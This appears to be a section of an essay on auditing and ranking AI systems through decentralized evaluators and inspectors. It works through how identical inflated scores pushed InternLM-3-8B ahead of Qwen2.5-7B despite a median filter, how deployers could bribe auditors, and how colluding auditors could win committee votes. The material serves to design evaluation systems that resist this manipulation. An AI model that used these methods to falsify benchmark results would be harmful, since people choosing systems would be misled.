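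The researchers took 100 real scores for the model InternLM-3-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced between 10% and 50% of them with the same inflated score. The model's honest average was 71.90, slightly below the 72.46 of a rival, Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing 10% of the scores raised the average to 72.70 and put the model ahead. This was the smallest share they tested, so they found no level of false reporting at which the filter kept the two models in the correct order. The filter might have protected a wider lead, since the models' honest averages were only 0.56 points apart.

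When half of the scores were false, the filter kept all 50 false scores and only ten honest ones. The false scores were identical, so the median moved next to them and most honest scores looked like outliers. Filtering raised the false share from 50% to 83%. The published margin of error also shrank as the score moved further from the truth, so the wrong result looked more precise.

The system divides a fixed reward among evaluators according to how close their scores are to the median, so with 50% of evaluators colluding, the colluders would have received more than half of the reward. Yang and colleagues conclude that the system needs some way to verify scores besides checking whether evaluators agree. Random re-runs would be a natural choice, because any auditor with access to the model can repeat the test.

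### Who audits the auditor?

If an auditor catches one of the invented failure reports against B, A's deployer would pay up to the $15,385 it would otherwise forfeit to have the auditor approve the report. If a second auditor rechecks one audit in ten, the first auditor's penalty for approving a false report must exceed $153,850 to make the bribe unprofitable. Each further level of auditing needs larger penalties, so the chain has to end in either an automated check or a person whom others trust.

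*Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) studies a system in which companies that store files audit each other to confirm that the files are still there. A program on a blockchain then verifies a random sample of the proofs behind their reports. The paper proves that honesty is the only equilibrium if the penalties are large enough and certain other conditions hold. The method depends on the program being able to verify every proof it samples, and there is no comparable proof that a legal memo is sound or that a piece of software has no remaining bugs.

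A committee vote is another option. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulated 15 honest and five malicious auditors over 600 rounds. Five of the 20, chosen at random, voted in each round. Fully honest auditors' stakes grew from 100 units to 189, while the malicious auditors lost nearly everything. But if the five malicious auditors had always voted together, they would have had a majority on about 7% of committees until their stakes ran low, and a deployer with $10,000 to gain may need to win only one committee's vote.

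How committees are paid can also distort their decisions. In *EigenAI*, verifiers share the money forfeited by anyone they find at fault, so they gain from guilty verdicts. This does little harm when others can repeat the comparison and expose a false verdict, but it would be risky for tasks that call for judgment.

All of these arrangements bring back some central authority, since chip makers vouch for attestations and somebody has to choose the inspectors. But these authorities do much less work than a central tester would. At a 5% audit rate, inspectors check 20 of the 400 tasks in the example, while a central tester would have to run all 400 to get as much information. Drawing inspectors at random from several organizations would make it harder for a deployer to know whom to bribe.

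### Late, private and disputed outcomes

Some results take a long time to appear. A security review may look fine until somebody finds a missed flaw a year later, and holding a $15,385 deposit for that year would cost a client about $770 in lost interest. The ranking could instead publish a provisional report and correct it later. The record that Chishti and colleagues propose has a field for later disputes and reversals. Polymarket's system also accepts "too early" as an answer, which keeps the question open, as Nechepurenko describes. Late corrections don't help people choosing a system now, and by the time a flaw appears the deployer may have replaced the system or changed its name.

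Other results involve private material, such as medical records or unpublished code, that clients can't show an inspector. Schnabl and colleagues' method could be adapted so that an auditor's program tests the result inside a trusted environment and publishes only the score. Zero-knowledge proofs, which verify a computation without revealing its data, don't require trust in the hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower. Chishti and colleagues note that adding random noise to protect privacy weakens the check. Secrecy also helps saboteurs, because a rival could give B a private task that no system could complete, then truthfully report that B failed.

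Results are hardest to audit when honest experts disagree about them. An attestation can prove which model scored a grant application, but not that the score was fair. If an auditor disagreed with honest clients 20% of the time, a 5% audit rate and a $15,385 forfeit would cost those clients an average of $154 per report. Penalties this large are reasonable only for facts that an auditor can settle, such as whether the job took place.

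Clients and deployers can reduce disagreement by choosing a test before the work starts, such as a list of checks that a repaired program must pass, but it is difficult to foresee every case. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that the creators of Polymarket questions had added to their rules. Of those that could be matched to a request for an answer, 83% came after the request but before anyone had proposed an outcome. A deployer that could clarify the rules for its own tasks this way could turn failures into successes without anyone filing a false report.
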